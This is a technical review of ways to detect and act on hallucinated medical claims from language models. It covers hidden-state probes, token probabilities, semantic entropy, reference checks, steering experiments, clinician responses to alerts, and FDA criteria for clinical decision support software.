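| Self-consistency | Repeated answers | Several more answers | Errors that recur every time |
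| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers, a way to compare meanings | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Errors that recur every time |
| Token-level detector for summaries | Hidden states, patient record, annotated summaries | Two passes through the model | False claims that the record supports |
| Reference check | An up-to-date reference, a way to compare claims with it | A search and a comparison per claim | Claims that the reference doesn't cover |

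The yes-probability is the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a statement is correct. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a high value means it was unsure what to write. For self-consistency, Mishra and colleagues drew three answers at random and counted how many agreed with the model's most likely answer. The table shows each method's average AUROC over the four writing styles in their study.

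| Model | Probe | Yes-probability | Self-consistency | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The yes-probability needs no training labels, and on the two larger models it did as well as the probe. Its score also fell less when the writing style changed, by 0.063 on average compared with 0.095 for the probe. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the probe's scores come from the best layer for each style, while the yes-probability involves no choice of layer.

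Mishra and colleagues argue that the probe still has the advantage of working before the model has generated an answer. In their set-up this saves almost no computation, because the model computes the probability of "Yes" in practically the same pass. The advantage would matter more for a long answer, because a probe could read the hidden states as the model writes, while getting the yes-probability requires asking the model a separate question about every claim.

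*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) combines the two approaches. It adds trainable vectors to the model's input, which act like a question optimised in training, and then reads the hidden states with a linear probe. With Qwen3 models, it detected errors better than ordinary linear probes on several datasets, including MedQA. But this improvement was on questions from the dataset used in training, where ordinary probes already do best.

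### Token probabilities and confidence

Token entropy did badly in Mishra and colleagues' tests, but token probabilities can work well on exams. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers to medical licensing questions with an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.82 for GPT-4. Entropy did about as well on those questions.

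The difference probably comes from what the probabilities measure. In a multiple-choice exam, the model's uncertainty about the next token is mostly uncertainty about which option is right. Mishra and colleagues averaged the entropy over up to 20 tokens, which also includes uncertainty about how to phrase the answer. Perplexity, which averages over a whole response, also did worse in the exam study, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B. A drug monitor has to work on free text, so the lower results are more relevant.

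Token probabilities also have a calibration problem, which medical training can change. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) measured the average probability that 16 general and medical models assigned to their chosen option on 100 MedQA questions. The table pairs some of the medical models with general models from similar families.

| General model | Accuracy | Confidence | Medical model | Accuracy | Confidence |
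|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | BioMistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.89 | MedQwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.69 | Qwen 3 Biomedical 8B | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | Meditron 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.50 |

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Mistral's was at least 0.53. BioMistral was about as accurate but far less overconfident, so a rule that flagged every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would flag many more of its answers than of Mistral's. Developers who use token probabilities therefore have to reset the cutoff after medical training, just as they would with a probe. Qwen 2.5 3B and its medical relative, however, both had an accuracy of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.90.

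### Asking the same question many times

Repeated answers can show whether a model has a stable answer at all, but different wordings complicate the comparison. "Twice daily" and "every 12 hours" should count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on general models of that time, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The method then computes

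H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of group c.

In one of their examples, a model was asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answered G12D. If seven of ten answers named G12C and three named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.61. If all ten named the same protein, it would be zero, whether or not that protein was the right one.

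Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for a version of the yes-probability and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from other datasets. But the classifier used only the model's final hidden state, and probes often do better at an earlier layer, so the comparison probably understates how well a probe can do.

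The later results of Han and colleagues and of Hardy and colleagues are more favourable to hidden states, because their detectors matched or beat methods based on repeated answers. Mishra and colleagues' self-consistency scores are a weaker test, because three repeated answers allow only four different scores.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* later tested semantic entropy on questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times, and each model grouped its own answers by meaning. This removes the need for a second model, but a model that confuses two findings might also group them together.

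### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. They say it doesn't help when a model has learned a mistake from its training data, since the model may repeat that mistake every time.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) shows how common stable errors are. The study asked six models, including MedGemma-27B, 150 MedQA questions ten times each. MedGemma gave its usual answer to a question 96% of the time, but only 87% of its answers were correct. If both figures are averages over the same runs, at most 4% of its answers differed from its usual ones, so at least 9% were wrong answers that it usually gave, which is more than two-thirds of its errors. The same calculation gives minimums of 8% to 18% for the other five models. A consistency check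 would have trouble catching these errors because the models usually repeat them.

Bolla and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on the reasons they gave. Each model listed five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and less often when the model's answers were more consistent (a correlation of −0.466). The researchers conclude that consistent answers may come from shortcuts, with the reasons added afterwards.

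That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A model that often changes its answer will also sometimes change it by chance after a concept is removed, which alone would produce a negative correlation. If several findings in a case point to the same diagnosis, a well-founded answer should stay the same when any one of them is removed. This could also explain why correct answers changed less often than wrong ones. The experiment does show that a stable answer with plausible reasons is poor evidence that the model relied on those reasons.

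Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. In Bolla and colleagues' tests, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their stated concepts. If two models learned the same mistake from similar training text, their agreement would make that mistake look more reliable.

### Comparing a summary with the patient's record

One wrong word or number in a clinical summary can make an otherwise correct sentence dangerous. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) built a detector that scores every token. They run an existing summary through a language model twice, once with the patient's hospital record included in the input and once without it. The record should make a supported word much easier to predict. For example, if including the record raises the probability of "metoprolol" from 2% to 30%, the record probably mentions the drug. If the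 probability stays at 2%, the drug may not have come from the record.

The detector feeds these changes, along with measurements of the hidden states and attention, into a classifier. Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models, in which medical experts had marked every unsupported passage. Unsupported tokens made up 7.3% of the doctors' summaries and 2.1% of the models' summaries.

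With BioMistral-7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on the doctors' summaries and 0.88 on the models' summaries. Because unsupported tokens are rare, Xiao and colleagues preferred AUPRC, roughly the average positive predictive value over all cutoffs. On the doctors' summaries, the detector had an AUPRC of 0.55, compared with 0.13 for the best of eight rival methods and about 0.07 for guessing. On the models' summaries, the kind of text a hospital would most want to check, the detector scored at most 0.28, so false alarms would still be a problem.

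Semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.64 with the two medical models for which Xiao and colleagues give full results. But they had to alter the method considerably, having the model explain each existing sentence ten times instead of repeating an answer, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the original method would perform on clinical questions. The new detector was clearly faster, processing 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while methods based on repeated outputs took seven to eight hours.

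General models sometimes did better than medical ones, and Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because medical training suppresses signs of uncertainty. The evidence for an effect of medical training is weak, though. All three general models beat their medical counterparts on the doctors' summaries, but two of the three medical models did better on the models' summaries.

Like the Truth Scores for attention heads, the detector measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so it can't catch a wrong dose that the summary copied from the record.

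### Checking answers against trial records

A monitor needs information from outside the model to catch an error that the model makes every time. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes CHECK, a system that compares answers with a database of clinical trials. CHECK is best known for reducing Llama 3.3 70B's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%.

The model answered 15 questions about each of 100 trials, such as how many patients took part and which serious side effects occurred. It received one of three kinds of information about the trial. A second copy of the model then judged whether a summary in the database supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither.

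| Information given to the model | Supported | Hallucination | Not covered | Judge's verdicts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Raw trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Database summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The fall to 0.3% therefore reflects the model reading the answer instead of guessing from a title, not how well CHECK detects errors. The raw record alone brought the rate down to 3.6%. In the last row, the model answered from the same summary the judge used to mark it, so the test mainly measures whether the model copied the summary faithfully. A language model also wrote the summaries, and if one gave the wrong number of patients, an answer repeating that number would count as supported. People reviewed samples of the summaries and of the judge's decisions, but this doesn't remove the circularity from the headline figure.

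The comparison is still useful evidence for retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. A model with the right document makes far fewer errors than one without it. But CHECK's test supplied that document, and a hospital system would have to find it first.

CHECK's detector is a separate classifier that needs no database when it runs. It flags answers based on uncertainty and disagreement in the token probabilities that five language models assign to them. On the trial questions, it had an AUROC of 0.95, caught 66% of the hallucinations, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the supported answers. At those rates, it would catch 33 of the 50 false claims in the earlier example and raise 38 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 46%.

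That would be much better than the probe, but the classifier may have had an easier task. Its training examples came from answers based on summaries, which were nearly all correct, and answers based on titles, which were often wrong, so it could have learned to tell detailed answers from vague ones. It also judged whole paragraphs, whereas a drug monitor would check atomic claims. On atomic claims, its AUROC was 0.90 for the trials and 0.76 for a second dataset, about diseases, in which GPT-4o had written the false paragraphs on request. The 0.76 is close to the average for Mishra and colleagues' probes.

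Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues also used the classifier to choose which exam questions to give more computation. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the MedQA questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Answering the 40% that the classifier rated most suspect 12 times each and taking a majority vote raised this to 92.1%, or about 15 more correct answers. The extra attempts may account for much of the gain. Repeating a random 40% of the questions instead would show how much the classifier contributed.

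### Does a probe add anything to retrieval?

Combining a probe with a reference check could help because they have different weaknesses. The reference check can catch an error that the model has learned as fact, and the probe gives a score even when the reference has no entry. How much the combination helps depends on which one runs first.

This example uses the same 1,000 drug claims and AUROC of 0.775, and assumes that looking up a claim always gives the right verdict if the reference covers it. If the reference covers every claim and the probe runs first, the system looks up only the 116 claims the probe flags. The lookups remove all 95 false alarms, but the system catches only 21 of the 50 false claims because it never checks the other 29. It does almost 900 fewer searches than it would if it looked up every claim.

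If the reference is used first and covers 84% of the claims, it catches 42 false ones. The probe then checks the remaining 160 claims, catches about three of the eight false ones and raises 15 false alarms. Even this small benefit may be an overestimate, because drugs missing from a reference are often new or rarely used. The language model may have little information about them too, which would weaken the probe's signal.

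CHECK resembles the second arrangement but uses a classifier based on token probabilities instead of a probe. When the database neither supported nor contradicted an answer, the classifier estimated the chance of a hallucination. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues checked the ten answers with the highest estimates and the ten with the lowest, and found that the classifier was wrong about one. This is encouraging, but 20 cases is a small sample, and the extremes are the easiest to get right.

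Xiao and colleagues' detector combines internal signals with a source text more directly. The change caused by adding the patient's record was the most useful single feature in their main classifiers, which suggests that a detector should measure how the model responds to the source as well as assess the claim. They already had the right record, though, so they didn't have to search for it.

Work on combining other methods with probes is at an early stage. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists such a combination as a possible next step. *Grounding Probes* (2026) takes the hidden states from a separate observer model, as Han and colleagues did in some of their tests.

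For drug claims, a direct test would compare a reference check, a probe and the two combined on the same answers, with each system allowed the same number of false alarms. It should give separate results for claims that the reference doesn't cover, where the probe could add the most. It should also test the model's yes-probability as an alternative to the probe, because a hospital that already has a reference check could add the yes-probability without training anything.

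## Acting on a warning in clinical use

Suppose a medical model advises a rheumatologist to "start methotrexate 15 mg daily" for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for this disease once a week, and taking this dose daily can be fatal. A probe gives the sentence a low score, so the software flags it. The flag doesn't locate an error or confirm that there is one, since most flags are false alarms when errors are rare. The software can withhold the sentence, look up the dose, check the sentence with a second model, mark it, or send it to a pharmacist or physician.

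### Five responses to one dosing claim

The fastest response to a warning is to withhold the claim. Obeso and colleagues built a proof of concept that declines to answer when their token-level probes indicate a high risk of hallucination. This works if the clinician knows that something is missing and can easily find the dose elsewhere. If the software silently deletes the methotrexate sentence, the advice might begin with the folic acid that usually accompanies the drug, and the clinician would have to guess why. A false alarm could also delete a correct warning, because probes sometimes flag true sentences that contain "not".

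Looking up the dose is a better first step here, because the product label gives a schedule. But the search has to match the disease as well as the drug. Some methotrexate labels also describe five-day courses of 15 to 30 mg daily for choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer, and a search that matches only the drug could return that passage and make the error look correct. Even the right passage doesn't establish whether 15 mg suits this patient, because the kidneys clear methotrexate, so poor kidney function makes it more toxic.

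Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often such a check is wrong in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model split the answers into atomic claims and compared each one with passages from four European guidelines. The researchers then reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker rejected on its first pass. The total includes repeats because they ran every question three times with four search methods.

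| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 47% |
| Wrongly rejected by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| In conflict with the guideline but in line with another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the rejected claims were real errors, so software that automatically rewrites rejected claims will often rewrite correct ones. After GPT-5.4 did the rewriting in this study, the final answers contained 49 real errors, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced. For the methotrexate claim, it would be safer to show the label's wording next to the sentence and let the clinician compare them.

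Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but this counts only errors in claims the checker still rejected. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, and the results suggested that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Each answer had about seven accepted claims, so if errors are independent, roughly one answer in five would contain an error the checker missed.

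A second model can help to separate real errors from false alarms. GPT-5.4 rechecked the smaller model's decisions using the same passages, and it rejected 234 of the 284 real errors but also 113 of the 235 claims that the smaller model had wrongly rejected. Requiring both models to reject a claim would have raised the share of real errors among the flags from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 real errors. Accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were also wrong more often (three of 11) than those it didn't dispute (two of 89). These numbers are small, and GPT-5.4 had written the original answers, so it may have shared their mistakes. Most large models would probably recognise a daily dose of methotrexate as dangerous, but both models could be wrong about a dose that a guideline changed last year.

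Marking the sentence keeps all the information on the screen and doesn't interrupt the clinician. Marking helps when marks are rare and the clinician can check the dose in a few seconds. The mark should cover "15 mg daily", with a note that the software couldn't confirm the schedule, since a low probe score doesn't show that the claim is false.

Unlike the automatic checks, a pharmacist or physician can consider the dose together with the patient's kidney function, other drugs and earlier treatment. This review takes time, so it makes most sense when an error could cause serious harm and the look-up has not settled the question. For the methotrexate claim, the software should first search the label's section on rheumatoid arthritis. If the label contradicts the claim, the software should show the conflict and hold any prescription based on the claim until someone has resolved the conflict.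 If the label supports the schedule but the patient has kidney disease, the software should send the claim to a pharmacist.

### Why steering is not yet a way to correct errors

Steering the model to write the right dose itself would be more convenient than any of these responses, but Vankadaru and colleagues found no benefit from steering medical models at a single layer. Two other studies tested a wider range of methods on general models and had little more success.

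Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, chose to study errors that should have been easy to correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each medical exam question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu classed the long wrong ones as "overthinking", since the model had reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question it usually got right. A probe distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, which is a weak signal because a classifier that never chose "overthinking" would have scored 66.7%.

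Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. They fell into five families:

- adding the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers
- adding the probe's own direction
- steering several layers at once
- steering along several directions at once
- using directions taken from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer

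None of them reliably improved accuracy. Steering aimed at the specific type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). One such test could miss a small gain, but the full set showed no consistent benefit, and neither did nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering did change 38% to 56% of the answers in three configurations that Liu examined more closely, but it did not reliably improve them.

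The likely reason is that the overthinking direction overlaps with information the model needs to answer the question. By Liu's measure, 88% of the overthinking direction was shared with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 answers but making 177 correct answers wrong. Removing random directions made almost no difference. A variant of the removal method lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

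These results cover only fixed linear changes. Liu trained a small neural network to edit the hidden states, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so correction may be possible. But the network changed 104 right answers to wrong ones while correcting 140 wrong answers, which would be hard to defend in a hospital.

A separate probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, was more useful. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions but fell to 0.610 on the independent test set. Liu attributes most of the fall to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The temperature was 0.8 for the training answers and 0.1 for the test answers. The probe still beat the best of five simple uncertainty measures, which scored 0.569.

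When the system answered only the 60% of test questions with the highest probe scores, its accuracy on them was 72.3%, 5.5 points above its accuracy on all questions. A majority vote over ten answers reached 72.7% without skipping any questions. The vote takes ten times as much computation, so the probe makes sense mainly where repeated answers are too slow or expensive.

### A triage model that missed the hazards its probe detected

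Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a much stronger internal signal but still couldn't use it to correct most errors. They gave two models 400 cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous because of, for example, a drug interaction or an overdose. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written responses identified only 65 of the 144 hazards.

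The paper tests four interventions. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. One of these fixed the values of features found by a sparse autoencoder, and the other two added the average difference between detected and missed hazards to a hidden state, at neighbouring layers. The table shows the best result the paper highlights for each intervention.

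| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Added difference, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Added difference, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the medical concepts did no better than changing random ones. The last two methods helped on balance, but only at high strength, and they left at least three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. These counts exclude the 256 harmless cases, so they leave out the extra false alarms that higher strength would cause.

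Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output, but they calculated it by subtracting the share of hazards detected from an AUROC, which measures something else. Their software also looked for certain keywords in the responses, and a better version of the software raised the share of recognised hazards from 45% to 73%.

The AUROC may be inflated. Half of the cases were vignettes written by a physician, 66% of which were hazardous, and the other half were real patient messages, only 6% of which were hazardous. A classifier that only distinguished vignettes from messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also averaged the hidden states over the patient's case, so it detects dangerous situations rather than false claims in an answer.

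Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe as an independent monitor that sends cases to a person for review. This use is more promising than steering, which worked poorly, but it needs to be tested on real messages alone, because their study had only 12 hazardous real messages.

### When the hospital can't read the hidden states

If a hospital uses a closed model through an interface, the developer could run the probe and return a score with each claim. The score would still be based on the activations of the model that wrote the claim, but the hospital couldn't refit the probe or check how it works, and would depend on the developer to retest it after updates. The hospital should at least ask for the raw scores, because it can't set its own cutoff if it receives only warnings.

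The alternative, as in Han and colleagues' tests, is to probe an open model as it reads the text. *Grounding Probes* tested this on responses from six models, using human labels for whether the supplied documents supported each response. A probe on the largest reading model had an AUROC of 0.811 for GPT-4's responses, 0.824 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 0.842 to 0.916 for those of four open models. Asking the reading models directly whether anything in a response was unsupported worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728 over all responses, although the researchers tried only one prompt.

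The reader model doesn't have to be large. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh and Paudel, 2026) compared seven readers, the largest about 18 times the size of the smallest, and their scores differed by only 2.3 percentage points. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026), which tested models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, found that an outside reader could match or beat the original model's hidden states at locating where a hallucination begins. Finding the exact starting point was hard, though. One detector that used the original model's states was right in 54% of its alarms but found only 23% of the starting points.

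An outside reader may know less about the drug than the closed model does, and has no access to that model's own uncertainty. The probe in *Grounding Probes* checks whether the supplied documents support a claim, so it could catch the methotrexate error only if those documents included the right passage. The paper does not claim that the probe works in medicine. It also reports that the default cutoff worked badly for the two models that made the fewest errors.

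In return, the hospital can keep the same probe when the closed model changes. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most about 0.02, though all six models dated from 2023. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text from models other than the one they were trained on.

### How clinicians respond to alerts and AI advice

None of these studies reports using an activation probe in patient care, and Obeso and colleagues write that robust deployment needs further work. The closest evidence on how clinicians would respond to a probe's warnings comes from ordinary medication alerts, most of which clinicians override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one hospital, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and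 reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss important alerts.

The response to an alert depends heavily on what the alert requires. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based system had flagged at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital.

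| Alert level | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The hospital didn't assign the levels at random, so the differences may partly reflect how serious the problems were. Still, highlighting a sentence resembles a reminder, and reminders stopped almost nothing. A probe raises too many false alarms to justify mandatory blocks, so a reasonable compromise is to ask the physician for a reason only when a look-up has confirmed the conflict. Dosing errors are a promising target because physicians withdrew or changed 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, compared with under 2% of those flagged for the wrong indication. The alert level may explain part of this gap, since the analysis by type of error didn't adjust for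 it.

Human review also needs enough time. In Shanghai, if an online pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system let the prescription through. Pharmacists didn't respond in time in 295 of the 1,384 cases sent to them. When pharmacists objected, physicians accepted the objection in 160 of 220 cases.

Clinicians can also trust AI advice too much. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave six cases and optional advice from GPT-4o to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. About 70% chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. Both groups were offered AI advice, so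 the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

A source that appears to support a wrong answer can make that answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, and in only eight of 23 if they thought one did. The more plausible errors may also have had the more convincing citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

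This is a risk for the look-up step, because the passage on choriocarcinoma would make the daily methotrexate dose look well supported. Clinicians might also take the absence of a flag as approval. Chanda and colleagues tested citations, not marks of uncertainty, so their results can't show whether a highlighted sentence would make physicians more careful.

Other clinicians rarely change their answers in response to AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were initially wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. Since reliance varies this much, a hospital should test warnings with its own staff and count both the errors the staff catch and the correct advice they reject.

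### Keeping the monitor valid

A monitor that works when installed can fail after a software update or a change in how clinicians write. A hospital can use this routine to find such failures.

1. **Refit and retest after every model update.** The team should keep a set of labelled claims from the hospital's own text and run it through each new version. It should then refit the probe, compare layers again and reset the cutoff on separate claims. Smaller changes also call for a retest. Liu's results suggest that a new temperature setting can weaken a probe, and loading the reader model at a different numerical precision cost the probes in *Grounding Probes* between 0.02 and 0.16 AUROC. A developer may change a closed model without notice, so the hospital should also run the test on a fixed schedule.

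2. **Sample unflagged claims.** Flags alone can't reveal what the monitor misses. A pharmacist should review a random sample of unflagged claims every month without seeing the scores, plus all those that a second model disputes. Masimov and colleagues combined two such groups by weighting each group's error rate by its share of accepted claims: (289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%. The unweighted rate of five errors in 100 would have been too high, because they had deliberately included every disputed claim. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen claims, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

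3. **Track false alarms by specialty.** A hospital-wide average can hide a department where the monitor doesn't work. In Shanghai, physicians stopped 43% of flagged prescriptions in ear, nose and throat medicine but under 2% in radiation oncology. A low rate could mean that the alerts are wrong or that physicians ignore good ones, so someone has to review a sample of the overridden flags.

4. **Check when and where the warning appears.** An accurate warning is useless if it reaches the wrong person or comes at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one alert that appeared when physicians opened the medication review before pharmacists had finished their part. Another, meant for hospital admissions, appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

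5. **Watch the number of flags after every rule change.** When pharmacists in Shanghai revised the children's dosing rule for one nasal spray, flags for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Physicians stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for that spray over the year, so most of these alerts seem to have been useful. A similar jump from a badly set probe could teach clinicians to ignore every warning within weeks, so the team should decide in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate before switching the monitor off.

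## What regulators expect of clinical decision support

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to advise doctors on anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The model reads a patient's record and writes advice such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily", and a probe flags claims with low scores. Too high a dose can cause fatal bleeding, and too low a dose can leave the patient at risk of a stroke. Before the company sells the software, it has to find out whether the software is legally a medical device, because that largely determines what evidence regulators will want. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on a product with such a probe, so any conclusion about this case has to be inferred from general rules.

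### The US exception for advice a clinician can check

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), which replaced a version issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance isn't binding, but its four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all four to qualify for the exclusion. The last column of the table applies the FDA's reasoning to anticoagulants.

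| Criterion | What the software must do | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart tracings | Detecting atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing before suggesting a drug |
| 2 | Display or analyse medical information, such as lab results and guidelines | Basing a dose on sources that nobody can verify |
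| 3 | Support health professionals with recommendations, without directing their judgment | Sending dose instructions straight to patients |
| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | Giving a dose with no explanation |

Under the third criterion, software may offer a prioritised list of options, and the FDA's examples include a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation. Software that recommends a single specific dose fails the criterion, because that is a treatment directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. For example, the FDA says software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This policy is less secure than the statutory exclusion, because the software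 is still legally subject to the device requirements and the FDA could decide to enforce them.

The fourth criterion matters most for a language model. The FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it covers and what data it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical validation. For each patient, the output should show the relevant information and anything missing or unexpected in the record.

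Doctors also need time to use this information. In an FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. In one FDA example, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin can qualify for the exclusion. In another, software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends an antidote is a device, partly because the decision is urgent. By the same reasoning, advice on a routine apixaban dose could qualify, but advice on reversing the drug in a bleeding patient could not.

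Two other examples show how much explanation the FDA expects. In the first, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs, but the software is still a device because the doctor can't see exactly which information it used, whether the developers kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In the second, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It is also a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

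### Applying the test to an apixaban dose

The US label for apixaban recommends 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily if the patient has at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

For an 83-year-old who weighs 57 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1, a simple program could show this rule, the date of the label and the patient's three values, then suggest 2.5 mg because two of the values meet the criteria. A doctor could check this in seconds. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify for the exclusion include programs whose recommendations on a prescription drug match the drug's current label, so this program has a strong case for exclusion.

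A fine-tuned model that produces the dose from its weights has a much weaker case for avoiding regulation, and is probably a device. Its training data may mix product labels with research papers, old guidelines and web pages, so the company can't easily show which source a dose came from. In its examples of software that offers only one option, the FDA says it would still regulate software whose information can't be traced to "well-understood and accepted sources". The model could write an explanation that cites the label, but Bolla and colleagues' experiments suggest that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

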